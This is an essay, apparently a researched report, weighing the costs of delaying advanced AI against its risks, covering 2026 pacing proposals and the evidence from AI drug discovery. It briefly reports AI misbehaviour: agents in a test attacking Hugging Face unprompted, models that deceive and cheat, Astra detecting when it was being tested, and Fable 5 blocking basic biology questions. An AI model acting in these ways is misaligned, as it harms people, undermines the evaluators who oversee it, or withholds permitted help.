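A simple example shows how a figure like 25% can arise. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1%. The value of their remaining life is proportional to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67, which gives a break-even risk of 25%. Ending cancer alone would cut the death rate by only about 16%, which in the same example gives a break-even risk of 8%, close to the 7% from Bostrom's formula.

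Such models are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024) summarised and extended Jones's work in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, and later found an error in the code that chose the best length of pause. The corrected code showed that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion. They imagine AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over society's main decisions. It either shares human goals or kills everyone at once. If it shares them, the economy grows by perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75%.

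With a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should accept a 45% risk if every doubling of income is worth the same. But they think each doubling is worth less as people get richer. At a rate of decline they consider realistic, the acceptable risk falls to 0.28%, and at a somewhat higher rate, to about 1 in 87,000. (Their text gives the first figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.) They conclude that the world should spend far more on making AI safe.

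| Expected benefit | Attitude to extra wealth or years | Break-even risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | All years count equally | 97% | Bostrom |
| 1,400 years of life | Discounted by 3% a year | 44% | Bostrom's equations |
| 10% growth | Each doubling of income counts equally | 33% | Jones |
| 10% growth | Extra wealth soon matters little | 2% or less | Jones |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | Extra wealth soon matters little | About 25% | Jones |
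| 30% growth | Extra wealth matters less and less | 0.28% | Growiec and Prettner |

The gap between the last two rows comes mainly from medicine. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare by what people consume and assume that AI does not lower anyone's ordinary risk of death. Their result is a strong argument against risking extinction for wealth, but it has little bearing on risking extinction for cures. Someone who rejects their conclusion has to show that AI would make people live much longer.

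They also point out that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the choice, rather than society as a whole. These people seem unusually willing to take risks, and competition may push them to take more. A launch could therefore go ahead at a level of risk that most people would refuse.

### Who agrees to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of AI, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but launching advanced AI would put everyone on earth at risk, including people who object. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He does not ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

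He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that an ordinary person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a thousand-year life. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but the model doesn't include what people say they would accept either. It calculates what would maximise their years of life and assumes that this is in their interest.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In online discussion of the paper, he described the person-affecting view as only one part of a fuller moral picture. Häggström finds this too convenient and accuses Bostrom of leaving himself free to retreat to a modest claim about one set of assumptions whenever anyone attacks the bold claim that the world should hurry. Bostrom does invite this criticism, because he disclaims policy advice in the paper and then offers "swift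 to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical conclusion.

### Who would get the extra years?

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching superintelligence earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the objection that a person who has already had 70 good years has less claim to more, and replies that people value extra years less in old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds were willing to give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

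This argument assumes that the worst off would receive the treatment. Many of them still don't get the cervical cancer vaccine, even though it is cheap. If only rich people lived longer, poor people would face the same risk of extinction with much less to gain.

Critics also say that some outcomes would be worse than death. A small group that controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's formula cannot represent this, because it always gives life after a successful launch a positive value. Adding even a modest chance of such a future would lower the break-even risk.

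### The wish that humanity should continue

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also represent the share of people who die. On this reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it would at least leave about 250 million people who could have children and carry on human culture, while the first would probably end humanity.

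Bostrom has replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he favours mass killing, but it does not explain why human extinction should count as no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

Bostrom's paper considers people's concern for their families. He accepts that an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might prefer an earlier one for the sake of a parent. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström says he also cares about future generations, which the calculation leaves out.

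Even a little concern for humanity's survival changes the result considerably. In the earlier example, launch comes after nine years, at a 32% risk. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make humanity more likely to survive, they would wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 16%.

Bostrom has argued in reply that governments already care far more about living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. That is true of most public spending, but it does not mean citizens would be indifferent to human extinction. Governments also plan more than a lifetime ahead for climate change and nuclear waste.

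### Longer life by another route

The case for accepting a high risk also assumes that people will go on dying at about the present rate unless someone launches superintelligence. If narrow AI or ordinary research slowed ageing first, there would be less need to hurry. Bostrom agrees, and gives the example of a treatment that cuts deaths from age-related decline by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for safer AI would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would at today's death rate.

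In another version of his model, the death rate falls to its lowest level as soon as superintelligence is ready to launch. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause is then longer, but not dramatically, partly because people are still impatient for a better life. With a lower discount rate, they would sometimes wait a long time for the danger to fall.

Critics complain that Bostrom treats the possibility of other research reversing ageing as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. This matters because if other research could reverse ageing within the lifetime of most people alive, superintelligence would add few years of life for them, and the main argument for accepting a high risk would disappear. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

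### Why break-even does not mean acceptable

A break-even risk is the level of risk at which a gamble becomes as bad as doing nothing. A gamble below that level is better than doing nothing, but it may still be worse than another option. A heart patient might accept an operation with a 30% risk of death if it were the only one on offer, but would be foolish to accept it if a better surgeon could operate next month with a 5% risk of death.

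Bostrom's own timing model shows the same thing. If the risk is 20% now and halves every year, an immediate launch would still beat never launching, because 20% is far below the 97% threshold. But waiting about two and a half years would cut the risk to around 3%, while about 6% of people would die in the meantime, even at the model's exaggerated death rate.

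## The case for taking longer

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, the AI professor Emma Pierson wrote that she was hoping for delays to the kind of AI Dario Amodei is trying to build. She has more to gain than most people from a quick cure for cancer. She carries an inherited mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40. Her mother has the same mutation and developed the disease at 45. Surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries in 2026, when she was 35. She also knows Amodei, whom she met as a student at Stanford and who helped her enter the field.

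Pierson doubts that such AI would cure cancer soon. Like Javorsky, she thinks researchers have too little data, and she notes that nobody can experiment on patients as freely as AI can play chess. She also thinks researchers haven't fully used the AI they already have. She would welcome more powerful AI if all it did was cure cancer, but she expects it to change much else, and too quickly for anyone to make sure the changes are good.

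Her example is Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use it to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked most basic biology questions. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. This early release did little for patients.

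Pierson doubts that a cure will come soon, so she expects to lose little by waiting. That makes her choice easier than the essay's title suggests. A patient with a year to live who believed Amodei's forecast might well choose differently. A stronger case for patience would hold even if that forecast were right.

### Why the stars can wait

Bostrom made such a case in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", though it begins with what looks like an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has around 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses roughly 100 trillion potential lives.

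Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would destroy entirely. If a civilisation among the stars could last a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that time. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save the same amount on average. He therefore judged a one-point cut in risk to be worth more than 10 million years of delay.

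This argument assumes the impersonal view. Bostrom noted in the same paper that speed matters much more on the person-affecting view, which he adopted for his 2026 model.

The two promised goods therefore differ in urgency. A cancer cure that arrives next year is too late for everyone who dies of cancer this year, but a trip to Proxima Centauri can wait, since the star is drifting towards the Sun and will be slightly closer in a thousand years than it is now.

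Waiting puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. The reachable volume depends on the cube of that distance, so it shrinks each year by about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord has given a similar figure, one part in five billion. If that were the only loss, cutting the risk of extinction by just 0.00000002 percentage points would justify a year's delay.

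But waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century was one in six, including one in ten from AI. That leaves about 7% for everything else, including engineered pandemics, which is roughly 0.07% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.07 percentage points to be worthwhile. Ord's numbers are rough, but on any similar estimate the other dangers matter millions of times more than the galaxies lost by waiting.

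*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges the argument differently. (Longtermists believe that protecting the far future is a moral priority.) The post argues that if AI replaced humanity, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the loss would not be astronomical because the AI could still spread across the universe. This reply works only if a future of AIs would be worth about as much as a human one. If the AIs felt nothing, or filled the galaxies with things of no value, the loss would be as large as Bostrom feared.

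Many people also object to letting the interests of trillions of possible future people outweigh those of patients alive today. They can still favour a delay, because protecting people already alive may be enough to justify one.

### What a one-year delay costs

The simplest calculation compares the people who would die during the delay with the people a catastrophe would kill:

required fall in extinction risk = deaths during the delay ÷ world population

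About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only the deaths from cancer, about 9.7 million a year, the threshold is 0.12 points.

Whether a year of safety work could achieve this depends partly on how large the initial risk is. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Others think the chance is much lower. The table shows how much of the risk a one-year delay would have to remove.

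| Extinction risk without the delay | Share to remove if AI would end all deaths | Share to remove if AI would end cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 76% | 12% |
| 0.5% | Impossible | 24% |

At Hinton's level of risk, even modest progress on safety would justify a year's delay. Bostrom's timing model gives shorter delays, mainly because it overstates how many people die each year. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by a twentieth each year, the model's best delay is zero, even though the risk would fall by one percentage point in the first year.

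The calculation counts every life equally and ignores future generations. The figure of 0.75 points also assumes that AI would prevent every death, including those from accidents and murders, which makes the delay look more harmful than it would be.

Counting years of life changes the result, because most people who die in a given year are old. If each of them would otherwise have lived another 20 years, while the average person alive has 40 left, both thresholds halve, to about 0.4 and 0.06 points. If AI reversed ageing, however, the threshold for all deaths would return to about 0.75 points, because a person who died during the delay and one who died in the catastrophe would each lose about 1,400 years of life.

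A delay would cause as many extra deaths if the cures arrived gradually as if they arrived all at once. Suppose AI would prevent 10% of deaths in its first year, 20% in its second and so on, up to 100% in its tenth. If it arrives a year late, 6.2 million more people die in each of those ten years, which again makes 62 million. The toll would be lower if AI never prevented all deaths, if other research (perhaps with narrower AI) would have found some of the cures anyway, or if doctors used the extra year to build the databases and trial networks that the AI would need.

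A delay that does not improve safety leads to more deaths with no benefit. It also adds to the danger if it lets a less careful developer take the lead.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to be able to slow down later and do not call for a pause now.

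The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, do not all agree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that he signed anyway because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

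In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for a slowdown, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

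He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when activists first called for one, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he says, already deceive and cheat in ways that researchers can study. If he is right, a year's delay now would improve safety far more than it would have in 2023.

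Amodei presents the slowdown as a way to get the benefits safely. He repeats his forecast of rapid cures, mentions that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago, and promises that progress "will still seem fast". On a simple count of lives, a two-year delay could lead to up to 124 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points to offset them. If the delay affects only cancer deaths, the figures are about 19 million and 0.24 points. If the risk is 10% and two years of work would halve it, the delay would cut the risk by 5 points, well above both thresholds.

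His proposal has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman agreed to match it. But Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

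On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for a law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

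In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He had already compared Amodei to a man driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude lie ahead once AI begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "year or two" that Amodei asked for. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

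Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that even two years would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls for an immediate pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

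His group's preferred plan, set out in the scenario *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, about 740 million people would die during the extra 12 years at today's rate. Counting only lives, the delay would be justified if it cut the risk by at least 9 percentage points, or by 1.4 points if AI would have prevented only cancer deaths. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could not expect a 9-point cut, but someone who thinks it is 50% might.

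Delay would do less harm if weaker AI kept producing treatments in the meantime, and the scenario does have the economy growing by 50% in 2032 alone. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, finds that growth so implausible that it doubts the whole scenario.

### Would everyone slow down?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a line quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. That is true if AI saves lives and the delay does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Most opponents of a slowdown make the more practical objection that not all companies and countries would take part.

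A company that slows down alone may not delay AI at all. If a rival takes its place, the cures and the dangers arrive just as soon, and the company that was willing to wait has less influence over both. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes this pressure at OpenAI, which paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security before it released its model Astra. Outside testers then found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and they could not say whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Like other companies, OpenAI needs rules it can keep while competing, and since 2025 its rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

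Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so slowing down to gain the year or two he wants would use up their whole lead. He therefore supports limits on sales of advanced chips to China, which might lengthen the lead. He also wants better protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But export controls may make China less willing to sign the agreement that a longer slowdown would need. Lifland would rather try for the agreement first, though he accepts that it might fail.

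Domestic competition is just as close. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Amodei now wants a law because it would bind both companies.

Critics disagree about who could run a slowdown well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but does not want Amodei to set the pace, since his company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies, which can afford lawyers, to shape the rules in ways that keep smaller rivals out. Both problems could add to a slowdown's drawbacks and reduce its benefits,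 but neither makes a faster race safer.

Haste could also delay the cures. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, Thornhill warns that a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation. Suppose a rushed release had a 20% chance of causing an accident that led governments to ban further development for ten years. The expected delay would be two years, equal to the longest slowdown Amodei proposed in September, and the accident itself would also harm people.

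## What AI has delivered in medicine so far

How many lives a slowdown would cost depends on how good AI is at producing treatments. Companies founded to discover drugs with AI have been trying for more than a decade. By mid-November 2026 the American regulator, the FDA, had not given full approval to any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Transformer reported in August that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market anywhere. A few weeks later China approved a drug whose makers use a similar label, though AI did only a small part of the work.

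### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

The industry has no agreed definition. Goldman Sachs, in the report that Faster, Please! summarises, counts a drug if AI played a central role in discovering, designing or selecting it before clinical testing. The bank's analysts distinguish three jobs that AI can do:

- *Repurposing* means finding a new use for an existing drug.
- *Design* means finding or improving a molecule that acts on a protein already known to matter in a disease.
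- *Target discovery* means picking out a protein that few or no researchers had connected with the disease.

If finding a new use for an existing drug counts, AI had its first success years ago. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, searched a large database of links between drugs, genes and diseases for an approved medicine that might help against the new coronavirus, and suggested the arthritis pill baricitinib. The FDA approved it for hospitalized COVID-19 patients in May 2022. Lists of AI-discovered drugs usually omit baricitinib because chemists had created it without AI long before.

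The Chinese drug Mprosevir treats mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026) describes how researchers at Westlake University and its partners found it. They searched a library of 49 billion compounds, each tagged with a strip of DNA that identifies it, for ones that stuck to their target, and found more than 100 promising molecules. AI cut the list to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. The researchers then spent two years improving the one they chose. AI spared them from making and testing about 90 molecules, but most of the narrowing came from the earlier search of the library.

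The project took three and a half years, from the first molecule to the end of the trials. That is extremely fast, partly because a mild case of COVID-19 is over within days or weeks, so a trial can soon show whether a drug works. The approval is conditional, which normally means that the company must supply more evidence later.

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
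| Baricitinib | Severe COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an existing pill | FDA approval in 2022 |
| Mprosevir | Mild to moderate COVID-19 | Cut a list of over 100 molecules to nine | Conditional approval in China |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess 13,000 molecules for a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody for a known target | Phase 3, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |
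| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Picked the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, with results due in October 2029 |
| Isomorphic Labs' drugs | Cancer and immune diseases | Designed the molecules | No announced trial in people |

In general, the more of the work AI did on a drug, the further that drug is from reaching patients, partly because the more ambitious methods are newer. The drugs closest to approval therefore provide the least evidence of what AI can do by itself.

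### Rentosertib, the fullest test

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly, and most die within about five years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. To develop rentosertib, a drug for the disease, Insilico Medicine used one AI system to search for proteins that might drive the scarring and another to generate molecules to block the chosen protein, TNIK. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) names both systems. Zuojun Xu, the Beijing lung specialist who leads the trials, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

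*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico's scientists took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for preclinical testing. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company has since cut its average for this stage to 13 months, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. These are the company's own figures, and the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to AI.

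Xu and his colleagues published the first results in patients in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. They had randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. They measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath, an amount that falls as the lungs stiffen. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. A patient with this disease can easily lose 200 millilitres in a year, so a gain of that size would be remarkable if it lasted.

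The trial was too small to settle this. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports margins of error from a gain of 10.9 to a gain of 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 millilitres for placebo. Combining the two gives a range of roughly −10 to +250 millilitres for the drug's advantage. The best guess is a substantial benefit, but chance could explain the whole difference. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

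The drug also caused problems. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or poor liver function. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose (67%) finished the course, compared with 88% on placebo. Losing a third of such a small group makes its average lung function result less reliable, because the patients who dropped out might have done worse than those who stayed.

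A much better test began in September 2026, when doctors gave rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 people over a year. Xu expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, so approval before 2030 looks unlikely.

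That date allows a rough estimate of how much time AI has saved. Insilico announced its chosen molecule in early 2021 and must have begun the search in about mid-2019. If the drug is approved in 2030, the whole process will have taken around 11 years. At the industry's usual pace, choosing the molecule would have taken 1 to 2.5 years longer, bringing the total to about 12 to 13.5 years. AI made the first stage about twice as fast, but it would have shortened the whole process by only 10 to 20%.

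### Zasocitinib, the drug closest to US approval

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes thick, scaly patches of skin. It blocks a protein called TYK2, which researchers already knew was a good target. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule by using physics to calculate how tightly compounds would bind to the protein, and it used machine learning to help assess more than 13,000 of them. The Japanese drug company Takeda bought the pill for $4 billion upfront in a 2022 deal.

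The evidence that it works is very strong. Two phase 3 trials enrolled 1,801 patients between them, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Patients took zasocitinib, a placebo or apremilast, an older pill. Takeda (2026) reported these results after 16 weeks:

| Outcome | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
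| Clear or almost clear skin | 69–71% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
| Completely clear skin | 34–40% | 7–8% | About 1% |
| Serious health problems, whatever the cause | 3.0% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

In another trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, an earlier drug. Both drugs block the same protein, so the better result probably comes from a better molecule. BioSpace's headline, *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, describes the drug as AI-designed.

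Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, was more modest, saying that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. It is fair to say that computers did much of the design and that AI helped, but physics-based simulation is decades older than the current wave of AI, and nobody has shown how much the machine learning added.

Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound. Approval would be an advance for patients who dislike injections, but a limited one for medicine, because doctors already have good treatments for psoriasis. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) lists a newly approved rival pill and another with strong trial results. Both cleared patients' skin about as well as zasocitinib did, though in separate trials. Drugs designed with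 computers also face Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem.

### Isomorphic Labs and the wait for a first patient

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company run by Demis Hassabis, would be a purer test because its methods come directly from AlphaFold. In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. By August 2026 the company had not yet given a drug to anyone and expected to start by the end of the year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding. It reported good preclinical results, "setting the stage for clinical entry", but did not announce a trial.

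The company has raised about $7.7 billion from investors. It says its latest system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to the most unfamiliar proteins. No outside group has confirmed this, and even if the claim is true, a medicine has to do more than bind well to a protein. The delay is awkward for a company whose founder speaks of designing drugs in weeks, but a year's delay is common in drug development and is weak evidence about whether the drugs will work.

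### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

Results for individual drugs can be misleading, so researchers have also counted how many AI-derived molecules get through each phase of clinical trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers molecules from companies that specialise in AI, up to the end of 2023. The table compares its counts with the FDA's figures for all drugs. The range shows the true success rates compatible with so few molecules.

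| Phase | AI-derived molecules that succeeded | Range allowing for chance | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | About 70% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | About 33% |
| 3 | Too few to count | – | 25–30% |

The phase 1 result looks good and is plausible, since that phase mainly tests safety and AI can already help predict which compounds are toxic. But 24 molecules are too few to rule out a true success rate of 70%. In phase 2, the AI-derived molecules did about as well as others. Ten molecules were too few to show that AI made no difference at this stage, and probably too few to prove even a doubling of the chance of success.

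Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. Its analysts looked at roughly 100 AI-developed drug candidates and estimated their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with 6% historically, with the largest gains in phases 1 and 2. That increase would reduce the number of candidates needed for each approved drug from about 17 to about ten.

But the FDA has approved none of the new molecules, so the 10% must include an assumption about how they will do in later stages. If AI-derived molecules passed phase 3 at the same rate as other drugs, about 27%, multiplying the rates in the table would give an overall success rate of 88% × 40% × 27%, or 9.5%. The same calculation gives 6% for all drugs. Nearly all of the estimated advantage would then come from the early phases, where success is easier and the samples are small.

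There are also good reasons to suspect that the two groups differ. Companies decide which molecules to call AI-derived, and they have little reason to use the label after a failure. Many of the AI-derived molecules, including zasocitinib, act on well-understood proteins, which improves their odds no matter who designs them. The mix of diseases also matters, because cancer drugs fail far more often than most. And a molecule counts as a success in phase 1 or 2 when its owner decides to continue, which a young company with only one promising drug is likely to do.

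AI drug companies have had some prominent failures. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug, EXS-21546, and BenevolentAI's treatment for dermatitis, BEN-2293, failed in phase 2a. Most drugs fail, so neither case disproves the AI approach. But both show that AI companies still face the usual problem that a well-designed molecule may do exactly what its makers intended and still not help the patient.

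### The cancer vaccine

The best cancer news of 2026 came from intismeran, a vaccine that Moderna and Merck make separately for each patient. It is for people who have had melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, surgically removed but are at risk of its return. Laboratories analyse a sample of the tumour to find its mutations, then make a strand of mRNA, the type of molecule used in Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The strand carries instructions for up to 34 of the tumour's abnormal proteins, according to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*. The patient's cells make these proteins, and the immune system learns to attack anything that carries them.

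The phase 3 trial enrolled 1,137 patients. Two thirds received up to nine doses of the vaccine with Keytruda, an established drug that stops tumours from switching off the immune system. The rest received Keytruda alone. KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* reported in October that 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were alive and free of cancer after two years, compared with 70% of the others. The vaccine therefore kept one extra patient free of cancer for every eight who received it.

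RTTNews' *Merck, Moderna Personalized MRNA Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk* (2026) also reports that the vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 58%, rather than 42%, when counting only from six months into treatment. The companies had planned this analysis in advance, and a vaccine needs time to work. But the analysis leaves out everyone whose cancer returned early, so the two groups may no longer be comparable, and 42% is the safer number.

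Nobody knows yet whether vaccinated patients live longer. Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, argues that avoiding a recurrence "really is survival in this case", as quoted in BioSpace's *Moderna stock nearly doubles*. An earlier trial gives him some support. BioSpace's *ASCO* reports that after five years the vaccine had roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death, and that overall survival also looked better. But that trial had only 157 patients and was not designed to measure survival.

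Investors had hoped for more, and Moderna's shares fell by more than 17% on the day the detailed results came out, though they had nearly quadrupled since August. Melanomas usually carry many mutations for the vaccine to target, and one analyst said melanoma "was supposed to be the best case". Trials will show whether the vaccine works less well against lung, bladder, kidney and other cancers, as his remark suggests.

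Several people in Silicon Valley claimed the vaccine as a success for AI. Transformer calls this a huge stretch, because machine learning is now routine in this kind of research and the vaccine was in human trials before ChatGPT existed. Moderna started testing the vaccine in people in 2017, well before September 2022, when Transformer says the first trials began. Patients in the phase 2 trial had completed five years of follow-up by June 2026.

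The optimists do have a point, though, because AI helps to design every patient's treatment. A tumour can have hundreds of mutations, most of them useless for a vaccine, and Moderna uses machine learning to predict which ones the immune system will respond to. The trial cannot show how much this contributes, because the algorithm chose the targets for every vaccinated patient and nobody compared them with patients whose targets had been chosen in a simpler way. This is also narrow AI doing one step of a method that people invented, which is much closer to Hassabis's idea of how AI will help with cancer than to Amodei's.

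### Laboratory findings from general models

The most direct evidence about more general AI comes from the laboratory. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, in which several copies of its Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google's researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists chose some of its suggestions to test, and several of these stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish. Many substances do that, and the drugs would still have to work in patients at tolerable doses.

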